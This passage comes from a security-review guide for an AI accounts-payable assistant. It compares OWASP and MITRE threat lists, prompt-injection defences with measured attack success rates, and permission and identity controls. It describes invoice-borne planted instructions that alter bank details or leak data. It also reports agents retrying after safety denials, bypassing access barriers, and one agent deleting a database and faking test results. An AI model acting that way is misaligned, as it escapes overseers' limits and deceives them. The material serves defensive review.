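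The playbooks label measures as proactive, reactive or detective, but the labels are unreliable. OWASP lists explicit user approval for financial tool calls as reactive, although the approval has to come before the call. The reviewer should look at how a control operates to work out when it acts.

OWASP also makes smaller mistakes. It introduces five playbooks and then gives six. The overview table assigns protocol abuse to Playbooks 3 and 4, which both contain relevant measures, but neither playbook's heading mentions the threat. Someone searching the headings would therefore conclude that OWASP offers no measures against it.

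### Two top-ten lists

OWASP also publishes shorter, ranked lists. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which it developed with more than 100 contributors and intended as a starting point for people who build and defend agents. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, lists the entries in order: agent goal hijack, tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents.

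Tool misuse on this list doesn't require an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises its causes as ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, so the entry can cover S6. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This raises the question of whether the assistant should be able to decide for itself to update a supplier's record.

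No entry's title on the list matches repudiation or resource overload. A reviewer who used only these ten entries might not notice that the shared database account hides which clerk asked for a change.

The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) published in August, covers language-model applications in general. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a company that sells application-security software, the LLM Applications list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. A review of the accounts-payable assistant needs both lists.

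Practitioners' votes decided earlier editions of the OWASP list. For 2026, OWASP compared the vote with a record of past incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 incidents (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Invicti reports that the vote carries three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incident data one-quarter.

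| Entry in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
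| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Unbounded consumption includes attacks that run up the cost of using a model. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the search technology used for retrieval and some forms of memory.

Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if victims rarely published what happened or if databases recorded an attack under the data leak it caused. For example, an instruction planted in one company's invoice mailbox might never appear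 in a public database.

By contrast, practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. Misinformation rose only two places because of the weighting. This matters for S3 and S6, where a clerk or the assistant acts on a wrong conclusion.

A threat's rank reflects many applications taken together and is a weak guide to its importance in one design. The 2026 list includes automatic image loading, the route by which data escaped in EchoLeak, under improper output handling, which ranks tenth. The same route is open in the accounts-payable assistant, and the reviewer would be wrong to treat it as minor because of its rank.

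### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, arranges its list, ATLAS, by what attackers do. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations for attacks on AI systems. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage, such as gathering information about the target, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also contains case studies. MITRE's data file links tactics to their counterparts in ATT&CK, its older, widely used catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, which helps security teams fit an AI attack into their existing records.

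ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. EC-Council, a training company, later counted 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so the reviewer should note the version used.

Each technique also has a maturity level that reflects the evidence for it. For example, a technique is "feasible" if someone has shown that it works in a research or academic setting. The reviewer can filter by maturity to set priorities, but a feasible technique may still be worth a scenario if the design is vulnerable to it and the harm would be severe.

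Mitigation records give a short reason for each match between a control and a technique. One ATLAS record, republished on the third-party site PromptRiskDB, matches the technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" with a control under which an agent inherits its user's permissions, so it should not be able to do anything the user could not. The stated reason is that this "can limit" an attacker's ability to abuse the agent's tools.

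The wording is suitably cautious. If the accounts-payable assistant inherited its permissions from a clerk responsible for thirty suppliers, an email that planted instructions in that clerk's session could no longer change every supplier's bank details, but it could still change those of the thirty. Another ATLAS mitigation on PromptRiskDB calls for human approval of an agent's actions, with more oversight for more serious consequences, but leaves the company to decide which actions are serious.

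MITRE (2026) has also used ATLAS to compare incidents. It mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS techniques, then looked for choke points, the techniques that attackers rely on. Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees serve a similar purpose within a single system. But ATLAS catalogues adversaries' behaviour, so it has no entry for S6, which involves no adversary.

### Crosswalks and the gap between mapping and effect

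A crosswalk is a table that links entries in one list to entries in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU's AI Act and frameworks from NIST and ISO. OWASP (2026) announced it alongside the Agent Control Standard, which covers enforcing rules while an agent runs.

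A crosswalk is most useful when a company already follows one of the frameworks. Suppose the accounts-payable company uses SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The reviewer uses the crosswalk to find the NIST controls that match the vulnerability behind a scenario, then asks for the company's existing records on them. If the company never adopted one of those controls, the reviewer has found a possible gap without inventing new requirements.

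Even if the company adopted the control, the reviewer still doesn't know whether it works against the scenario. A separate mapping, a diagram in *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026), shows why. It places agent goal hijack beside two SP 800-53 controls, SI-10 and AC-4. SI-10 requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid, and AC-4 requires it to enforce rules about where information may flow.

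The company might implement SI-10 by checking that each attachment is a PDF below a certain size, that the invoice has a number, and that the amount is positive. These checks are sensible, and an auditor could confirm each one. However, an invoice with planted instructions would pass them all, because its format is valid and a free-text field may contain any sentence. The company would have implemented SI-10 without making S2 any less likely.

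For AC-4, the company might restrict web requests to approved sites. In S1, this would stop supplier data from leaving through the web fetch tool, but not through email. It would not prevent S2, because the altered account number travels only over connections the company has approved.

The company could also apply AC-4 to the database by rejecting any change to a bank account number that comes from the assistant's account. That would be an enforced control, and it would prevent S2 from happening through the supplier update tool. The crosswalk entry would be the same for the web restriction and the database rule, so the reviewer can learn only from the configuration where the company applied the control and which flows it restricted.

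Mappings also go out of date when the frameworks change. An appendix to the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks and, according to Invicti, gives the exact version of each. A reviewer using ATLAS's latest monthly release would have to check whether the mapping still holds.

### NIST's planned overlays

SP 800-53 was written for information systems in general, so many of its controls leave details for the organisation to fill in. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set the values the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could therefore settle some of the choices in the AC-4 example, such as which flows an agent's operator should restrict.

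NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and security controls for AI developers. The accounts-payable assistant would fall under single agents.

NIST has not issued an agent overlay, even in draft, according to its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026. The project had released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, which was a discussion draft to prepare for a first public draft. If a supplier claims its agent complies with the NIST agent overlay, the reviewer should ask which document the supplier means.

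On 20 October NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, following an executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The five use cases are the same, and older documents keep the old name. The "SI" in SI-10 is unrelated. It stands for System and Information Integrity, one of the catalogue's control families.

### How far to rely on lists

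Published lists can help reviewers find threats they would otherwise miss. Checking the assistant against OWASP's guide took about an hour of reading and produced two scenarios that the path method had missed. Lists also give people common names for threats and controls. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports from its own work that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It gives no figures, but researchers have run experiments to test whether catalogues help reviewers.

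The case against them begins with overlap. This is one reasonable way to match the six scenarios to OWASP's three lists:

| Scenario | Threat guide | Agentic Top 10 | LLM Top 10 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1. Supplier data leaves | Goal manipulation; tool misuse | Goal hijack; tool misuse | Prompt injection; information disclosure; improper output handling |
| S2. Bank details change | Goal manipulation; tool misuse; privilege compromise | Goal hijack; tool misuse; privilege abuse | Prompt injection; excessive agency |
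| S3. False invoice looks genuine | Human manipulation, in part | Exploitation of human trust, in part | Misinformation, in part |
| S4. Planted note persists | Memory poisoning | Memory and context poisoning | Prompt injection |
| S5. Converter changes | Supply chain compromise; protocol abuse | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| S6. Assistant oversteps | Misaligned behaviour | Tool misuse | Excessive agency |

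S2 matches eight list entries and S3 matches three, none of them well. Either scenario can end with the company paying money it doesn't owe. If the company blocked changes to the bank-account field, a manager counting entries could report progress on eight threats after that one fix, but a false invoice would still get through. Reviewers should therefore count scenarios and use list entries only to label them.

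Shared names help less when the same label covers different things. OWASP lists an incident at Replit, a coding platform, under supply chain attacks, although no supplier had tampered with anything. An agent deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP attributes this to poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox, and prompts that ran without validation. The incident is a close precedent for S6, but someone researching agents that overstep would be unlikely to look for it under supply chain attacks.

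Vague measures are also easy to mark as done without checking whether they protect anything. OWASP recommends strict policies on access to tools, and the company could point to the permission list for the assistant's database account, even though that list lets every session change every supplier's record. The reviewer should count a measure only if they can name the component that applies it, the setting that turns it on, the document that shows the setting, and the scenario it affects.

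The order of work also matters. A reviewer who starts from a list tends to ask whether each entry has a control, and almost any system has something that can be listed under "access control". After writing S2, the reviewer can ask whether anything stops the assistant from changing that account number.

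## Controls that rely on a model: training, prompts and filters

Commercial language models come with some protection against prompt injection because their developers train them to resist planted instructions. A company that builds on one can add to this protection by changing the prompt, filtering the model's input and output, or having a second model check the first one's actions. These are all model-dependent controls, so the reviewer needs to know how often they fail. Published failure rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, sometimes for the same control.

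### Where each control acts

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, while text from a tool should count only as information. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one way to strengthen this ranking. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, and uses those attacks to train new models to ignore planted instructions and still finish the user's task.

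Training acts inside the model, so it covers every input, including any that the reviewer missed. But the only trace of it in a company's own documents is the model's name and version, and the amount of training is a poor guide to its quality. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of one small model, one on 7,132 working attacks found by an automated tool and the other on 4,282 found by a different tool. At their most successful, new attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks for the copy trained on the larger collection and 11 of 40 for the other. The test was small and used known weak spots, but the pattern held in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They partly blame repetition, because a tool that finds one successful attack tends to reword it thousands of times. A supplier's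 claim to have tested against thousands of attacks therefore doesn't show how many kinds of attack the tests covered.

Prompt marking happens when the software assembles the context. In spotlighting, the software adds markers that separate trusted text from outside text, and the standing instructions explain what the markers mean. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. The reviewer can confirm either technique from the prompt template.

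A classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. An input classifier checks an email or document before it enters the context, and an output classifier checks the response before anyone sees it or acts on it. If the classifier flags something, ordinary software withholds it. In the accounts-payable assistant, an input classifier would have to cover emails, converted documents and web pages, since one that checked only the clerk's request would miss everything outsiders write. The reviewer should also check what happens when the classifier is unavailable, because the software may be set to let text through unchecked.

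Filtering can prevent an agent from completing its task, because blocking a document also blocks the data that the agent needed. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a classifier called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than the researchers' own training method, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. In an accounts department, this would delay payments to genuine suppliers.

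A checking model can review a tool call before it runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Auto-review, a feature of the company's coding agent, Codex. When the agent tries to run certain commands outside a restricted area, a second model checks whether they are safe. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, the software blocks the command and instructs the agent not to attempt anything similar. This control still depends on a model, even though ordinary software blocks the command, because the second model decides whether the command is safe.

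The first model may also try to get around the refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after Auto-review had denied a request. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. The reviewer should find out which tool calls go to the checking model and whether another tool could achieve the same result without that check.

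A checking model that compares each supplier update with the clerk's request might catch S6, in which the clerk asked only for an explanation. An input classifier would miss S6 and S3 because neither involves planted instructions.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences. The original evaluations had mostly used a fixed set of known attacks or weak automated ones, whereas this paper used adaptive attackers, who change their approach to suit each defence. Some were automated, and others were people in an online contest with more than 500 participants. Ten of the defences mainly concern prompt injection, and the other two mainly concern jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's own rules.

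| Kind of control | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt marking | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifier | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Comparison of two runs | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

MELON runs the model a second time on the same outside text, but with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, MELON attributes them to the outside text.

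Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often, with rates as low as 1% against the two forms of prompt marking and 2% against MetaSecAlign on a public test of agents. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The rates in the table aren't forecasts for the accounts-payable assistant. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers ample computing power and let those attacking classifiers see a confidence score. An attacker who emails an invoice wouldn't see that score, although a determined one might buy the same classifier and practise on it. The tests also varied by defence, so small differences between rows are meaningless. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful in practice because they are easy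 to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

But their results do show that a low success rate for fixed attacks gives the reviewer almost no information about how well the defence would work against an attacker who studies it.

### How much the choice of model matters

Bazinska and colleagues gave 34 models the same attacks in the same situations to find out how much depends on the model alone. They described ten applications as threat snapshots, each covering a single call to the model, and turned them into a game. The 947 people they recruited produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers kept the 210 strongest.

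Each application came in three versions. The first had a short set of standing instructions, the second had more detailed instructions and sometimes additional harmless data, and the third had the short instructions plus a judge, a second call to the same model to check for attacks. Bazinska and colleagues ran 21 attacks against every model in each of the 30 resulting snapshots. They repeated each attack five times because a model can respond differently to the same text, for a total of 3,150 trials per model.

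Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model in all three versions. It is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and in general size made no meaningful difference to security. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, except in the very smallest models. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. The ranking also changed with the type of task, so a company choosing a model for an agent that calls tools should look at the results for tool calls.

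The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and averages how fully each attack achieved its aim, so a score of 0.34 doesn't mean that 34% of attacks succeeded. The score also depends heavily on which attacks are included. The 210 strongest averaged 0.56 across models, while the weaker ones that Bazinska and colleagues released publicly averaged 0.18. A supplier that ran the public version could report a much better score without improving its model.

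Players wrote the attacks against seven models that have since been replaced, and the attacks don't adapt to the model under test. The benchmark also doesn't measure how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model. That likelihood is high for the accounts-payable assistant because its mailbox is open.

### What recent system cards report

A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests the developer ran on it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct attacks by users. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the accounts-payable assistant, because its users are employees and the outside text it reads comes from strangers.

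However, OpenAI also used GPT-Red, which generated the attacks for these tests, to train Astra. Better evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large contest that involved staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and American government institutes. On 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

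Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) cites these figures.

The cards alone don't show how much of the roughly fourfold gap between Astra's and Opus 5's rates is real. Anthropic's comparison gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card gives the same model 27.0%, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or settings.

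A common test avoids this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for models from many developers and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Replacing one model with another can change the risk a great deal, so the reviewer should revisit the review whenever the model is replaced.

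### Whether the test matches the system

An attack success rate applies to the configuration that the developer tested. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's system card. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

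Those safeguards can account for most of the protection. For Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The rate fell to zero with safeguards on and reasoning off, contrary to Bazinska and colleagues' general finding that reasoning helps. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but those tests used Anthropic's own software. A company that calls Opus 5 from its own program may have none of that software.

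If the assistant's supplier quotes the zero for Opus 5, the reviewer should ask for three documents: the export that names the model version, the settings that show which safeguards are on, and the description of the test. The zero is a result for a browser agent, so it doesn't describe an assistant that reads invoices. If the assistant runs on the later Opus 5.5, the result doesn't describe its model either.

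The number also depends on what the developer counts. A rate per attempt is the share of all tries that succeed. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one try succeeds, and it is usually higher. Neither rate measures a company's chance of suffering a breach, which also depends on how many people attack the company and what its agent can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same distinction between OpenAI's percentages and the chance of a breach.

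### Repeated attempts

PYMNTS reports a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's defences by an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk. Repetition shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 14% over 15 attempts, passes 50% at the 69th, and reaches about 63% over 100. Someone who wants to change a supplier's bank details can send the accounts mailbox 100 emails over a few months for almost nothing.

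Attempts are independent if the result of one does not affect the next. Developers' figures for different numbers of attempts give a rough check of whether this holds. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the final column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Reported rate | Rate if independent |
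|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

In every row, the reported rate is lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after many attempts. This is probably because an average hides differences between situations. In an extreme case, a 1% average could come from 100 situations, with every attack working in one and none working in the other 99. More attempts in any of those 99 would never succeed. Attempts that reword the same attack also tend to fail together.

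Independence can fail in the other direction too. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt, and a success rate measured with fixed attacks doesn't include this. For prompt marking, the rate rose from 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with attacks that adapted. An attacker can also reuse an attack that works on one company against others that run the same product. But the defender may notice failed attempts and block the sender, if the system records them and somebody reviews the records.

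The reviewer should therefore use a measured rate for many attempts if one exists, and otherwise treat the formula as a rough guide. The formula isn't an upper limit for an adaptive attacker.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Model-dependent controls look more useful against overstepping. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes easy. It counted outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and disclosed data. It then added a confirmation policy to the prompt, with instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user.

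| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

For Sol, a few paragraphs of instructions prevented most of the unauthorised transactions. Nasr and colleagues found that prompts gave almost no protection against adaptive attackers, but an honest mistake involves no attacker. A prompt rule requiring confirmation of changes to bank details would therefore be a reasonable measure against S6 but a weak one against S2.

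The policy had less room to improve the newer model's behavior, and the model's rate of disclosed data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). In another test, the models ran into barriers such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke failures, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower, but a model that tries to get around barriers in about a fifth of test runs still needs firm limits on what it can access.

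### Whether model behaviour counts as a control

Some security specialists don't count model behaviour as a security control. Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud provider AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They point out that users can talk an agent out of its instructions. They want the company's existing access system to withhold from the model any record the employee isn't cleared to see, and a separate program to check every tool call.

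Access rules are easier to assess in a paper review than controls that rely on a model. A reviewer can check in a configuration export whether a rule exists, and repeated attacks don't weaken it. To judge how often a model resists attacks, the reviewer has to rely on someone else's test, and the result may change with the model's next version.

Developers measure the model's resistance and treat it as one layer among several. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI describes the model alone as "one layer of robustness in our safety stack", with classifiers and other safeguards around it. But for harm that nobody prompted, it calls the model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended) the "primary lever", with monitoring as an additional layer. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, Madhu Shashanka of the data-security company Concentric AI accepts that controls on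 model behaviour lower the rate of bad outcomes, but says that they never bring it to zero and that access decisions set the limit on harm.

Everyone here agrees that a model can fail, but they disagree about whether making failure less likely deserves credit in a security assessment. The international standard's definition of a control supports the developers' position, because it includes any measure that modifies risk. Some scenarios also have no obvious access rule. In S3, the clerk and the assistant are both entitled to read the false invoice, and a model that notices something odd about it may be one of the few technical measures available. Rittenhouse and Johnson themselves recommend filters that remove personal data from an agent's output, and such filters may rely on a classifier.

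Their rule is more convincing for S2. The attacker can try again with little effort, the payment may be impossible to recover, and an enforced rule can protect the bank-account field, so even a good success rate is a weak reason to leave that field open to the assistant.

The choice between the two views changes what the reviewer writes in the control matrix:

| Item | If model behaviour never counts | If it counts as a measured layer |
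|---|---|---|
| Effect of training on S2 | None; assume the model follows the planted instruction | Makes S2 less likely |
| Evidence | Model version, noted as background | Model version, safeguards, attacks used, number of attempts, whether attackers adapted |
| Severity of S2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Status if no other control applies | Uncontrolled | Reduced but still open |

Under the layered view, an entry for an assistant built on GPT-6 Astra might read: "This control lowers the likelihood of S2. With safeguards on, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, based on 1,810 fixed attacks from contests in early 2026. The test covered coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks, but not an invoice mailbox. There is no result for attackers who adapt to this system." The word "prevents" doesn't belong in the entry under either view. If the supplier can't provide the test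 behind a percentage, the reviewer should write "effect unknown" instead.

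## Limits on reach: permissions, tool-call rules, sandboxes and network filters

A company that can't rely on the model to refuse a planted instruction can still limit what the model's tool calls can do. It can reduce the permissions of the accounts the agent uses, check each call against written rules, and restrict the machine and network the agent runs on. These are enforced controls, and a reviewer will find most of the evidence for them in configuration exports.

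### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

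Hardy didn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because it had been correct until the programmers gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and couldn't indicate which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names didn't solve the problem, because some users had good reason to write to that directory. The programmers then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

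Hardy's solution was the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

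The accounts-payable assistant is in the same position as the compiler. A stranger can't log in to the supplier database, but the assistant's service account can change every record in it. In S2, the assistant uses that access to enter the new account number from the stranger's email. The database accepts the change because it comes from a valid service account and is within that account's permissions.

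Hardy's remedy needs some adjustment for a language model. The programmers in his example knew which purpose each line of code served, so they could have attached the right ticket to each write. A model can't reliably distinguish the clerk's request from the stranger's email, so ordinary software has to decide what authority a session has, preferably before the model reads anything from outside.

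### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. To apply it, the reviewer lists the agent's jobs and compares the permissions each job requires with those the agent holds while doing it.

| Clerk's request | What the assistant needs | What it can do without |
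|---|---|---|
| Process the morning's mail | Mailbox, converter, supplier lookup, web fetch | Changing records, sending email |
| Explain why an invoice doesn't match | One invoice, one supplier's record | Changing records, sending email, web fetch |
| Correct a supplier's postal address | The address field of one record | Every other field and record |

With permissions set this way, S6 would cause no harm. The clerk asked why an invoice didn't match, so the assistant couldn't replace the account number or email the supplier. S2 would fail during ordinary mail processing for the same reason. S1 would still be possible, because the assistant could send data out in a web request or through an image in its summary.

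The strength of this control depends on how the system decides which job's permissions to apply. If the clerk picks the job from a menu, ordinary software sets the permissions. If a model infers the job from the clerk's free-text request, the permissions depend on the model's judgment, which outsiders can influence whenever a clerk pastes a supplier's message into the request.

A table can list all the jobs in an accounts department, but a general office assistant has too many to list. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable when a company deploys it. A reviewer who finds a broad permission with the explanation "the agent might need it" should record the permission as unjustified and ask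 which job uses it.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The usual advice on confused deputies covers only part of the problem. OWASP describes a user who tricks an agent with higher privileges into running database queries that the user could not run directly. It recommends limiting the agent's rights and checking that the person submitting the prompt is authorized to take the action. That check would not stop S2 when the supplier is one of the clerk's own thirty, because the clerk is authorized even though the instruction comes from someone else.

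Letting the assistant act under the clerk's own login is one way to narrow its reach, and it is quick to set up. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, warns against sharing credentials because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. A login may also open systems missing from the agent's tool list. If the clerk's password works in the payment system, an assistant that holds the password may be able to approve invoices, even though the diagram shows no payment tool.

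The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and have it act on behalf of a named clerk. Booth and colleagues propose linking user identities to agents in this way so that someone is accountable for what the agent does. They are considering standards such as OAuth, under which a service issues a piece of data, called a token, that grants its holder specified access. They are also considering SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity so that, for example, a database can check which program is calling.

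The company can also issue a credential for a single task that expires within minutes. For example, the credential could give access to one field in one supplier's record for ten minutes. Many agents instead use the same fixed key for months. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

These measures work together. If *C* is the set of actions open to the clerk, *A* the set open to the agent, and *T* the set that the task requires, a well-designed system permits only

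*C* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

that is, the actions that appear in all three sets. The table shows the difference for a request to correct one supplier's record.

| Arrangement | Records that a planted instruction could change | Whom the database log names | How long a stolen credential works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account, as now | All suppliers | The service account | Until someone replaces it |
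| Clerk's own login | The clerk's thirty, plus anything else the login opens | The clerk | Until the clerk changes the password |
| Agent identity acting for the clerk | The clerk's thirty at most | The agent and the clerk | Until the token expires |
| Task credential for that identity | One supplier | The agent, the clerk and the task | Minutes |

Limiting a credential's lifetime and limiting its scope protect against different things. Expiry limits the use of a stolen credential but gives little protection against a planted instruction, which takes effect while the assistant is working and its credential is still valid. If a supplier documents only that tokens expire after ten minutes, the reviewer should ask what a token permits during those ten minutes.

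An agent with its own identity can still take illegitimate actions. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on joint guidance from government agencies, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while their audit log entries look normal. The guidance recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

NIST has not yet finished a guide to agent identity. Booth and colleagues wrote a draft concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to gather comments, and its scope excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

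### How a policy engine decides

Permissions on an account are often coarse. A mail server can give the assistant the right to send email, but it may have no setting for "only to this session's supplier". A policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies written rules to each request, can make finer distinctions. For a tool call, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes a call, naming the tool and filling in its arguments, such as the recipient and the body of an email.
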